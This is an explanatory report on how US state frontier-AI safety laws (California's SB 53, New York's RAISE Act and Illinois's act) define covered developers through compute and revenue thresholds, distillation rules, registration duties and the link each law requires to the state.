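The committee followed the working group in using compute as a first filter. But the group had wanted that filter to pick out developers for closer scrutiny, and the revenue test shows only whether a developer can afford the duties, not how risky its model is. The test fits the aim of protecting start-ups, which the group had accepted as a reason for using revenue, but it does not address the trade groups' point about small companies with dangerous models.

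The amendment made that problem worse. The July version had only one tier, so a company with $90 million in revenue would have had no duties as a developer under the bill, even if it had trained the world's most powerful model.

### Two tiers and a $500 million line, September 5

The bill changed again on the Assembly floor. The September 5 text raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and created a lower tier for developers that met only the compute test. It also limited the main duties to models above 10^26 operations, so a covered developer no longer had to account for its smaller models. The changes were substantial enough to send the bill back to the privacy committee for a second hearing.

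For that hearing, on September 11, the committee's staff listed changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). These include the higher revenue threshold, the exclusion of smaller models, a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the removal of independent audits, which the July amendments would have required from 2030.

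Adam Billen of Encode told the committee that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Wiener also mentioned working with the administration, and when Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Neither Wiener nor Billen told the committee who had proposed the $500 million figure, but Wiener said the threshold was meant to avoid giving start-ups the same obligations as "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI."

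The lower tier had a different origin. Newsom complained in his veto message that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, and MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* reports that Wiener responded by requiring a transparency report from every frontier developer. This only partly met his complaint, because the new tier covered companies with modest revenue only if they had trained very large models.

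Suppose three companies have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One has no revenue, one has $200 million and one has $5 billion. The July 8 text would have given all three the full set of duties. The July 16 amendments would have exempted the company without revenue and kept the full set for the other two. The September 5 text keeps the full set for the $5 billion company, reduces the $200 million company's obligations to the basic duties, and applies those basic duties to the company without revenue as well.

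At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked about malicious developers with less than $500 million in revenue who could stay "under the radar." Wiener replied that lawmakers could put more obligations on start-ups, but that start-ups lacked the resources of large companies, and that no law could stop someone determined to ignore it. Only the point about resources supports a revenue line, because companies of any size could ignore the law. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that whistleblower protections would help employees reveal dangers that a developer would not report itself.

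In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups still objected to a test based on developer size. They wrote that the bill now covered models above the compute threshold only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. This was true only of the heavier duties, because the lower tier had no revenue requirement.

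The committee approved the bill 12–1. The Assembly passed it 45–7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The summaries that legislators received before those votes, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) and the Assembly's version, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), both correctly describe the two tiers. But they also reprint an older statement from Wiener's office that mentions only the compute test and the attorney general's power to adjust it, a power that the September amendments had removed.

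### Who is a frontier developer

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built only to design proteins would probably fail the second and third conditions, however much compute its developer used.

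The compute threshold applies to each model separately. A company that trains two unrelated models with 6 × 10^25 operations each has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total but has no frontier model.

A model's compute count includes the original training run and any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies afterward. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model.

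A frontier developer is a person or company that has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, so the law applies before a model is finished or released. Because the definition includes compute that the developer "intends to use," a developer that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is covered as soon as the run starts.

The developer's plans therefore matter. In the reinforcement learning example, a company that had planned both stages would be a frontier developer as soon as pre-training began. If it decided on the extra training only later, it would become one when it made that decision. An outsider would need to see the company's internal plans to tell the difference. The definition also doesn't specify what happens when a developer abandons a run early, after perhaps 4 × 10^25 operations.

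The definition clearly covers developers of completed models, because it includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. It sets no cutoff date, so a model finished before the law took effect in January 2026 counts. A developer does not lose its status by going several years without training another.

The developer must also itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This condition matters most for companies that build on other people's models. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company downloads it and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The modified model is a frontier model because its total, counting the original run, is 1.1 × 10^26 operations. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so on the most natural reading neither is a frontier developer, and no one would have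 duties under the law for that model.

The same condition protects anyone who fine-tunes a model that was already above the threshold. Under the final text of SB 1047, a company could become responsible for a covered model after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, whereas under SB 53 it would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself. The trade groups had also asked for a clause clarifying that the original developer isn't responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the enacted definitions don't include one.

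A company is a frontier developer if it trains a frontier model, not if it merely has enough computing power to do so. A cloud company could own enough chips to train dozens of frontier models and still fall outside the law if it trained none. The committee's analyses are unclear on this point. The July analysis described large developers as those with access to 10^26 operations per second, which is a speed, while the bill's threshold was the total number of operations used for a model.

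None of these definitions requires a link to California, although Wiener told the September hearing that the law applies to companies doing business there.

### Whose revenue counts, and for which year

The $500 million threshold for large frontier developers applies to gross revenue, the money a business takes in before subtracting costs. A developer with $600 million in sales exceeds the threshold even if it lost $3 billion that year. Money from investors is not revenue, so a developer that has raised $3 billion but sold nothing falls below the threshold.

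The definition counts revenue from anywhere in the world and from any line of business, not just AI. Income from advertising or groceries is included.

The July version counted only the developer's own revenue, so a rich company could have stayed below the threshold by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. The final version adds the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A frontier developer with $5 million in revenue is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent takes in $40 billion. So is one with $300 million if a sister company has $250 million. The sister company is not itself a frontier developer unless it passes the compute test.

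The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a growing company can become a "large frontier developer" only in January. For example, suppose a frontier developer with no affiliates had $180 million in revenue in 2025. If its 2026 revenue passes $500 million in October and reaches $620 million by the end of December, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027.

Throughout 2026, the company's status depends on its 2025 revenue of $180 million, so it has only the basic duties, even after October. On January 1, 2027, the relevant figure becomes $620 million, and the company becomes a large frontier developer. The definition includes no grace period for writing and publishing the required safety framework, so in practice the company would need to start work in 2026. If it released a new frontier model on December 15, 2026, it would need to publish only the basic transparency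 report, but if it waited until January 15, 2027, it would also have to include summaries of its risk assessments.

The delay also applies when revenue falls. If the company's revenue dropped to $450 million in 2027, it would stay in the upper tier until January 1, 2028.

AI companies often announce annualized revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This can be far above the number the law uses. A company that took in $50 million in December 2026 could announce annualized revenue of $600 million. But if it took in only $300 million over the whole year, it would stay in the lower tier throughout 2027.

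### Duties in each tier

The table shows the main duties. Large frontier developers must meet those in both columns. Critical safety incidents include a death or injury caused by the loss of control of a frontier model. The Office of Emergency Services, a state agency, receives the reports.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; review it yearly; publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
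| Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than release | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also summarize the risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
| Models used inside the company | No regular report | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
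| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No extra duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | The same rule applies to statements about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

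Wiener told the committee that companies below the revenue line would have to disclose "basic high level safety details," but the transparency report required of them contains less than he described. Besides the facts in the table, it must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer and the kinds of output the model produces, such as text or images. Nothing in it concerns testing or danger, except perhaps the intended uses and restrictions on use. Most developers would publish this information anyway when they launch a product.

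Incident reporting is a more significant duty for the lower tier. A company with no revenue has the same 15 days as Google to report that someone was injured after its model's weights were stolen. It may learn of fewer incidents, though, because the law does not require it to adopt a framework for identifying them. Civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules apply only to large frontier developers.

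According to Wiener, the whistleblower protections also cover smaller models. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from a model trained with 10^25 operations. An employee of a company whose largest model used that much compute could not rely on the protections, because the rules bind only frontier developers.

### What the legislature admitted about smaller developers

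The legislature explained the law's scope in its opening findings. In finding (k), it called for a law that would follow the frontier of AI research and warn the public of serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems, without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In finding (n), it acknowledged that models built by smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

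Finding (k) groups small companies with companies behind the frontier, but finding (n) separates them, and the law also treats them differently. A small company at the frontier meets the compute threshold and has the basic duties, but the revenue test exempts it from the others. A company behind the frontier that has never used 10^26 operations on a model has no duties as a frontier developer, even if it earns billions. The legislature could extend the other duties to more small frontier companies by lowering the revenue threshold, but it would need a lower compute threshold or a different measure to reach companies behind the frontier.

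The legislature gave no evidence for placing these dangers in the future, and the working group had already pointed to DeepSeek. But a model can be influential without being able to help cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The DeepSeek example does not show that small companies' models were that dangerous by 2025.

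The July drafts contained nearly the same two findings. To act on the second, they required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal promptly if the office found that smaller or trailing developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The September amendments removed that duty. The Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year, but the law directs it to keep them focused on "well-resourced" developers and those at the frontier, rather than on the companies described in finding (n).

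## New York and Illinois adopt a similar test, 2025 to 2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The act covered developers based on their spending on computing instead of their revenue. It also covered some distilled models, which no California bill had clearly done since the first draft of SB 1047. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to replace the spending test with California's test and remove the coverage of distilled models. Illinois adopted the same thresholds in July 2026.

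### The definitions that passed in June 2025

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared the bill's safety plans to seat belts and airbags. The bill passed 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly, according to the sum of the party totals in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (Mowshowitz, 2025).

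The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The second covered models produced by "knowledge distillation" from a model that met the first, if the compute for the distilled model cost over $5 million.

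Duties applied only to a "large developer," meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt and publish a safety protocol and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

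As in SB 1047, developers calculated compute cost themselves from market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. New York included only the "final training run," so failed attempts and preliminary experiments did not count toward the $100 million threshold. The cost test left the same gap as in SB 1047. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post noticed that the act would not cover a run of 10^26 operations costing $99 million.

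The $100 million threshold for a company's total spending mattered only to developers whose frontier models were all distilled, because a single frontier model trained from scratch already cost that much.

### A lab that spends $6 million on a distilled model

A lab could spend $6 million on compute to train a smaller model on answers from another company's frontier model, which cost $200 million to train. At Jack Clark's early-2024 price of $2 per chip-hour, $6 million buys about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. The smaller model fails the first test, but it qualifies under the distillation clause if its capabilities are "similar or equivalent" to the frontier model's.

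The lab itself has no duties. It has trained a frontier model, but it has spent only $6 million of the $100 million that would make it a large developer. Sixteen such models would cost $96 million, so it would become a large developer with the seventeenth. Distilled models that cost $5 million or less would not count toward the total, because they would not be frontier models. A lab could spend $490 million on 100 distilled models, at $4.9 million each, and still have no duties.

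The clause had a more immediate effect on companies that were already large developers. If a company spent $300 million on its main model and $6 million on a smaller version distilled from it, it needed a safety protocol before deploying either one. Mowshowitz relayed a forecast by OpenAI's o3-pro model that most distillations costing over $5 million would come from companies that also trained the largest models. In the same forecast, about six American companies would be training frontier models by 2029, and about six others would be spending more than $5 million to distill them. Those others would still have needed to spend more than $100 million in total before the act applied to them.

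During the spring, the $5 million figure moved into the definition of a frontier model. In the bill introduced on March 27, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a distilled model counted as a frontier model whatever it cost. A developer counted as large only if at least one of its frontier models had cost over $5 million and it also met the $100 million total. The change mainly helped large developers, since under the March text a company the size of Google would have needed a safety protocol for a model it distilled for $50,000. It made little difference to small labs, which fell below the $100 million total in both versions.

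Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought the floor also protected outsiders, such as a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models and whose intern then distilled a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. But the March text would not have covered that fund either, because both spending tests in that text counted only spending on frontier models.

The definition of distillation left several ways out:

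- It covered only "supervised" learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A lab that used the teacher to grade its student's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that the clause did not apply.
- The teacher had to meet the first test itself, so a model distilled from a distilled model fell outside.
- The student's developer had to know how much compute the teacher's developer had used and what it cost, which companies often keep secret. SB 1047's June 2024 draft had required original developers to give fine-tuners the compute figure, but the RAISE Act had no similar rule.

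The March text had also required anyone planning a model that would make them a large developer to publish a safety protocol before training it. The June text dropped this requirement, so a company training its first frontier model had no duties until it finished. The legislature also dropped whistleblower protections and a yearly outside audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* still lists the audit among the act's requirements. The legislature added the required link to New York, which remains in the law.

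### What the sponsors wanted from the distillation clause

Bores explained the clause in *The RAISE Act*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the March draft. He said it was "largely in response to DeepSeek," whose low-cost models had attracted worldwide attention that January. Without it, he argued, the bill would not cover similar developers in the future. He did not want the law to apply only to the "first movers" while others, especially overseas, introduced similar risks by training on those companies' models. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the treatment of distilled models the biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of SB 1047.

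Bores acknowledged that the clause would not have covered the DeepSeek model that prompted it. He believed that model was distilled from OpenAI's o1, which he said had not reached the 10^26 operations the bill required of a frontier model.

Using a more powerful teacher model would not have been enough to bring DeepSeek under the bill. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, recalled that DeepSeek had put the training cost of its V3 model at about $6 million. This is the case worked through above, in which the model qualifies but the lab does not. Bores said a future version of DeepSeek would have to meet all the bill's requirements, but he also stressed that the bill did not apply to anyone who had spent less than $100 million on training. The requirements would therefore apply only once DeepSeek had spent over $100 million on frontier models, and Bores gave 20 distillations at $5 million each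 as one way to reach that threshold.

Bores wanted to cover cheap imitations of frontier models, but he also wanted to reassure start-ups that they had nothing to fear. The $100 million total served the second aim but worked against the first. As passed, the clause could have covered a wealthy company that built many distilled models, but not a newcomer with one very capable model.

Chamber of Progress, which opposed the New York bill, called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups," according to Mowshowitz. He replied that none of them would have to do anything, which was true of any company that had spent less than $100 million on training.

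The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open-source AI, had a better argument. In *RAISE Act Campaign*, it objected that a covered open-source developer would have to assess the risks of any smaller model that someone else distilled from its own. The act's text partly supports this objection, because a safety protocol had to describe tests of whether a frontier model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. That wording covers distilled models costing over $5 million, but not every small model, as the group suggested it would.

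### The governor's agreement

New York's legislature traditionally does not send a bill to the governor until the governor asks for it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the governor can wait until the end of the year to request controversial bills. In June 2023, for example, the legislature passed a ban on noncompete agreements. Hochul waited until December 22 to request the bill, then vetoed it. This custom gave her six months to bargain over the RAISE Act with a credible threat of a veto.

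Hochul used that time to negotiate the amendment. Industry groups had wanted to stop the bill altogether, and Andreessen Horowitz had circulated a memo against it before it passed, according to Mowshowitz. In the memo she issued when she signed the bill, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, Hochul described an agreement with the legislature on published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office. Her memo does not mention the revenue test or the removal of the distillation clause, so it is not evidence of who first asked for them.

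New York had practical reasons to copy California. SB 53 was already law, and developers could prepare for both states at once. On December 11, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws and complained of "50 discordant" sets of state rules. Bores had used the same approach on an earlier bill about employees' inventions. He told Labenz that he had copied a California law exactly, and that technology companies supported the bill because it created no extra work.

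The industry's campaign against Bores, who was then running for Congress, continued after the amendment. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, had paid for attack ads against him, partly over the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). The committee had raised more than $125 million.

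Hochul signed the June text unchanged in December 2025, and lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, on March 19, 2026, according to the copy published by Counsel Stack. On March 27, she signed the amendment, which moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The old definitions were therefore nominally in force for eight days.

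### Coverage gained and lost

The amendment, as published by the New York State Legislature, repeals and replaces the whole June article. The new article adopts California's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, including the $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states use the same figures for both thresholds.

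The table compares how the two texts treat some hypothetical developers with a link to New York. "Full duties" means the duties of a large developer under the June text and of a large frontier developer under the amended text.

| Developer | June 2025 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $102 million on 17 distilled models, each far below 10^26 operations | Full duties | No duties |
| Spends $300 million on one general-purpose model with 4 × 10^26 operations; has $50 million in revenue | Full duties | Basic duties |
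| Trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $70 million; has $2 billion in revenue | No duties | Full duties |
| Trains a protein-design model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million | Full duties | Probably no duties |
| Has just begun training its first frontier model | No duties until it finishes | Covered from the start of training |
| Buys all rights to another company's frontier model but has trained none itself | Full duties pass to the buyer | No duties |

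The amendment does little to change whether the law covers the largest companies, because they exceed both the old spending test and the new revenue test. It mostly affects distillers and start-ups with large budgets and few sales. Distillers are no longer covered unless they use more than 10^26 operations of their own on a model. The start-ups move from full duties to basic ones, much like those in California's lower tier.

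New York's amended text drops the cost test, so a training run above 10^26 operations counts even if falling prices bring its cost well below $100 million. Like SB 53, it also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the June text did not mention.

The basic tier is also new, since the June text placed duties only on "large" developers. But the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. A company with $50 million in revenue must report an incident within 72 hours, but the act sets no fine for failing to.

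The definition of "deploy" also narrowed. In June it included a developer's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so a company needed a safety protocol before using a model internally. It now means making a model available to a third party. For internal use, large frontier developers instead have the same framework and reporting duties as in California.

New York's amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. It also removed the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The new definitions determine which developers must meet the remaining requirements.

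### Universities and Empire AI

Under the June text, accredited colleges and universities were not large developers "to the extent" that they engaged in academic research. Bores told Labenz that the bill was aimed at commercial pressure to skip safety steps, and that he did not see the same pressure in academic work.

The amended act exempts research on AI models only at accredited colleges and universities in New York State. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model and made it available in New York would have been exempt under the June text but would not be now. The exemption covers only research, so a New York university that sold access to a frontier model as a business would probably have the same duties as any other developer for that activity.

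The amendment added an exemption for the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed group of research institutions that shares computing power, and its associated institute. This exemption has no condition about academic research.

The switch to a revenue test made the exemptions more important. Under the June text, a university needed one only if it spent over $100 million on training. After the amendment, a university that crossed the compute threshold could, without an exemption, become a large frontier developer because of tuition, grants and hospital income unrelated to AI. SB 53 contains no explicit academic exemption, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a Californian university in that position would have full duties under that law.

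### Disclosure statements and shared costs

Unlike California, New York prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026, section 1428 of the act). They must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

The statement gives the company's business names, its main address, the address of each New York office and three contacts for official inquiries. It must also include a list of owners:

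- A privately held company lists everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it, and everyone who did so at any time in the previous five years.
- A publicly traded company lists only those who own at least 50 percent.

A start-up may therefore have to name most of its main investors, while a listed company with widely held shares may not have to name anyone. Developers must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially or the frontier model changes owner.

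The Department of Financial Services divides the running costs among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares." The section does not specify whether the shares are equal or based on, for example, revenue. If the costs were $10 million a year and eight companies paid equally, each would owe $1.25 million. A ninth company would reduce each share to about $1.11 million, so registered companies have a financial reason to tell the state about a competitor that should have registered but hasn't.

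After notice and a hearing, the state office can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, plus any share of the costs it owes. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the revenue of a company just over the $500 million line. This penalty is in addition to any other under the act, so the attorney general might also sue. The drafting is flawed, because the penalty applies to a person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model," a term the act never defines. The office would presumably read it as a large frontier developer's frontier model.

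The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. California has no equivalent register. Developers mostly judge their own status, so it is useful for outsiders to have an official record of which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. The list cannot show which companies have wrongly decided that they aren't covered, though the absence of a well-known company would be easy to notice.

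### The portal and the enforcement unit

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, runs the system. Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The same day, she said the state would begin directing large developers to register in November (*New York plans November registration push for large AI developers*, 2026).

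DIGIT opened the registration portal on November 10, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that must register, but this is the outlet's own reading of the law. The state's announcement names no covered company, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters what would happen if a company failed to register.

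On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit, which was still hiring. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) adds that the unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy. DIGIT thus handles registration, incident reports and the daily penalty, while the ASSET Unit sues for the larger penalties.

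None of these November reports names a company that had registered. This is weak evidence about compliance, because companies still had more than six weeks left when James made her announcement.

The deadline is awkward for a company near the revenue threshold. As in California, the company's status can change on January 1 with no grace period, but it may not know its 2026 revenue until it closes its books in early 2027. If that revenue is $505 million, just over the threshold, the company will have needed a statement on file since January 1. Such a company would be wise to register early, even if this puts it on the public list in a year when its revenue falls just below the threshold.

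### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to three law firms, including Greenberg Traurig in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as July 7.

The Illinois act applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and places heavier duties on those with annual gross revenue above $500 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The revenue threshold applies to the developer's revenue in the preceding year. Capitol News Illinois describes the act as covering models that generate over $500 million a year. Under that reading, a company with $10 billion in sales would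 avoid the heavier duties if its AI model brought in only $100 million, but the law firms' accounts all apply the test to the company's revenue.

The main difference is that Illinois requires a company above both thresholds to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. California and New York dropped audit requirements from earlier drafts and impose no such duty. Crossing $500 million in revenue therefore costs a developer more in Illinois than in the other two states.

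Illinois also protects employees who raise safety concerns, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. California does too, but New York's RAISE Act does not. Illinois's maximum penalties match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce them.

Most of the act's provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's law, and the safety framework and audit requirements follow later, according to Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins dates the audit requirement to January 1, 2028. A company's 2027 revenue will therefore determine whether it must hire an auditor in the first year of that requirement. The later framework date will make little difference to companies that are already large frontier developers in California, which has required them to publish a framework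 since January 2026.

Only a handful of models exceeded the compute threshold in the summer of 2026, but analysts expected about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The number of developers will be smaller, because one company can train many models. But if the forecast is right, more companies with modest revenue will cross the compute threshold, and how much all three states require of them will depend on the $500 million revenue threshold.

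## What link to the state is required

A company can exceed the compute and revenue thresholds without having an office, server or customer in California or New York. Whether either state's law covers that company depends on the link to the state that the law requires, known as the in-state nexus. Many state laws apply to companies "doing business" in the state, but neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act uses that test. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. SB 53 does not specify a required link, so a court would have to find one in general legal principles.

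### California's silence

SB 53 imposes duties on any "person" who counts as a frontier developer. The text in AGORA does not define "person" or say where the person, the training or the model's users must be. The closest it comes to a local condition is in the whistleblower provisions, which let an employee seek an injunction in any county where the violation allegedly occurred or where the person "resides or transacts business." That clause only determines which county's court hears the case.

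Some lawyers nonetheless describe a local condition. Alston & Bird's *California Focuses on Large AI Models* says the law covers developers of models "made available to users in California." Senator Wiener told legislators that it applied to companies doing business in the state, and had said the same of SB 1047 in 2024. Both are sensible guesses at how a court might limit the law, but they would cover different companies. A company that gives its model away to Californians meets Alston & Bird's condition but may not be doing business in the state. A company that sells accounting software in Los Angeles but uses its frontier model only in its Tokyo office meets only Wiener's.

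Read literally, SB 53 covers a Korean company that trains its model in Seoul and serves only Koreans. If the company lost control of the model and it injured someone in Busan, the company would have 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The legislature probably did not intend this.

### New York's two tests

Under section 1425 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State." Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) reproduces the same provision from the original act.

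The rule applies to each model separately, so a developer that offers one frontier model in New York and keeps another entirely abroad has duties only for the first. The "in part" requirement is easy to meet, since a model is probably developed partly in the state if a team in Manhattan prepares its training data or a data center in Buffalo handles some of the training. The law doesn't say who must operate the model, so a model can be "operating" in New York because a customer, or someone unconnected to the developer, runs it there. The word also covers a model that a developer's staff use in a New York office before release, although the amended definition of deployment no longer includes such use.

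The registration requirement in section 1428 is narrower than section 1425, which requires only that the model be in the state. In the version published by the New York State Senate, section 1428 applies only if a large frontier developer itself develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state.

A hypothetical foreign company illustrates the difference. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, had $2 billion in revenue last year, and has no office or staff in the United States.

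| What happens | SB 53 as written | New York, section 1425 | New York, section 1428 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells access to New Yorkers, with the model running on servers abroad | Covered | Covered, because it deploys the model in New York | Must register |
| It only posts the weights on a public website | Covered | Unclear until someone runs the model in New York | Unclear |
| An unrelated American host runs those weights on computers in New York | Covered | Covered, because the model is operating in New York | The host's activity does not require the company to register |

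Selling access to a subscriber in Brooklyn clearly counts as deployment in New York, because the subscriber is a third party who can use the model. This holds even if all the computation happens abroad, since the act only requires deployment "in part" in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who "make their models available in New York," which includes the seller. Section 1425 also covers models that are only developed or operating there.

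The American host has no duties of its own because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, companies that only host or license other people's models are not frontier developers. The foreign company's model is operating in New York, so on a literal reading the company must publish a safety framework and report incidents, even if it does not know about the host. The transparency report requirement is harder to apply, because the report is due no later than deployment. If nobody in New York could be said to have the model when the company posted the weights, the deadline passed before the act applied.

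The daily penalty in section 1428 does not appear to apply to the host. It covers "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure, but the clause refers to a disclosure filed "as required by this section," and only large frontier developers have to file one.

### Where a public download takes place

Posting weights on a public website counts as deployment in both states, but neither act specifies where that deployment happens.

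A model might count as deployed everywhere that people can download it. The definition supports this reading, because a developer can make a model available before anyone downloads it. But a single upload would then deploy the model in New York and almost everywhere else, so the words "in New York State" would exclude almost no public release. Courts are reluctant to read a limit in a way that gives it so little effect.

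Deployment could instead happen where the developer acts. On that view, a company that uploads weights from Paris deploys them in France, even if 10,000 New Yorkers download them. This is hard to reconcile with how access is sold, since a company selling access from abroad also acts outside New York but clearly has customers there.

A compromise reading would treat a developer as deploying a model in New York once someone there downloads it. That would give the law's wording some effect without ignoring the users. But the developer may not know where its downloads come from, so it could become subject to the registration rule without realizing it.

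The choice of website might matter too. Hugging Face, the best-known site for open weights, is based in New York and stores and copies the files it receives, so a developer that uploads weights there arguably makes them available to a third party in the state. The developer could answer that the site only passes the files on. If uploading to Hugging Face did count, a developer could remove this link to New York by moving the files to a site based in another state, which would have little to do with any risk to New Yorkers.

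The uncertainty under section 1425 would not last long for a popular model, because someone in New York would soon run it. The place of deployment would still matter for registration under section 1428. New York can settle the point without new legislation because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act. The firm says SB 53 gives no similar power to the agency that oversees it. In California, a court or the legislature would have to settle the point.

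### A law that does require doing business in California

California's legislature included an express test in its climate-risk law, SB 261, which it passed in 2023, two years before SB 53. Unlike SB 53, SB 261 applies only to companies that were formed under American law and do business in California. Both laws have a $500 million revenue threshold. SB 261 requires companies to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change and how they are reducing them.

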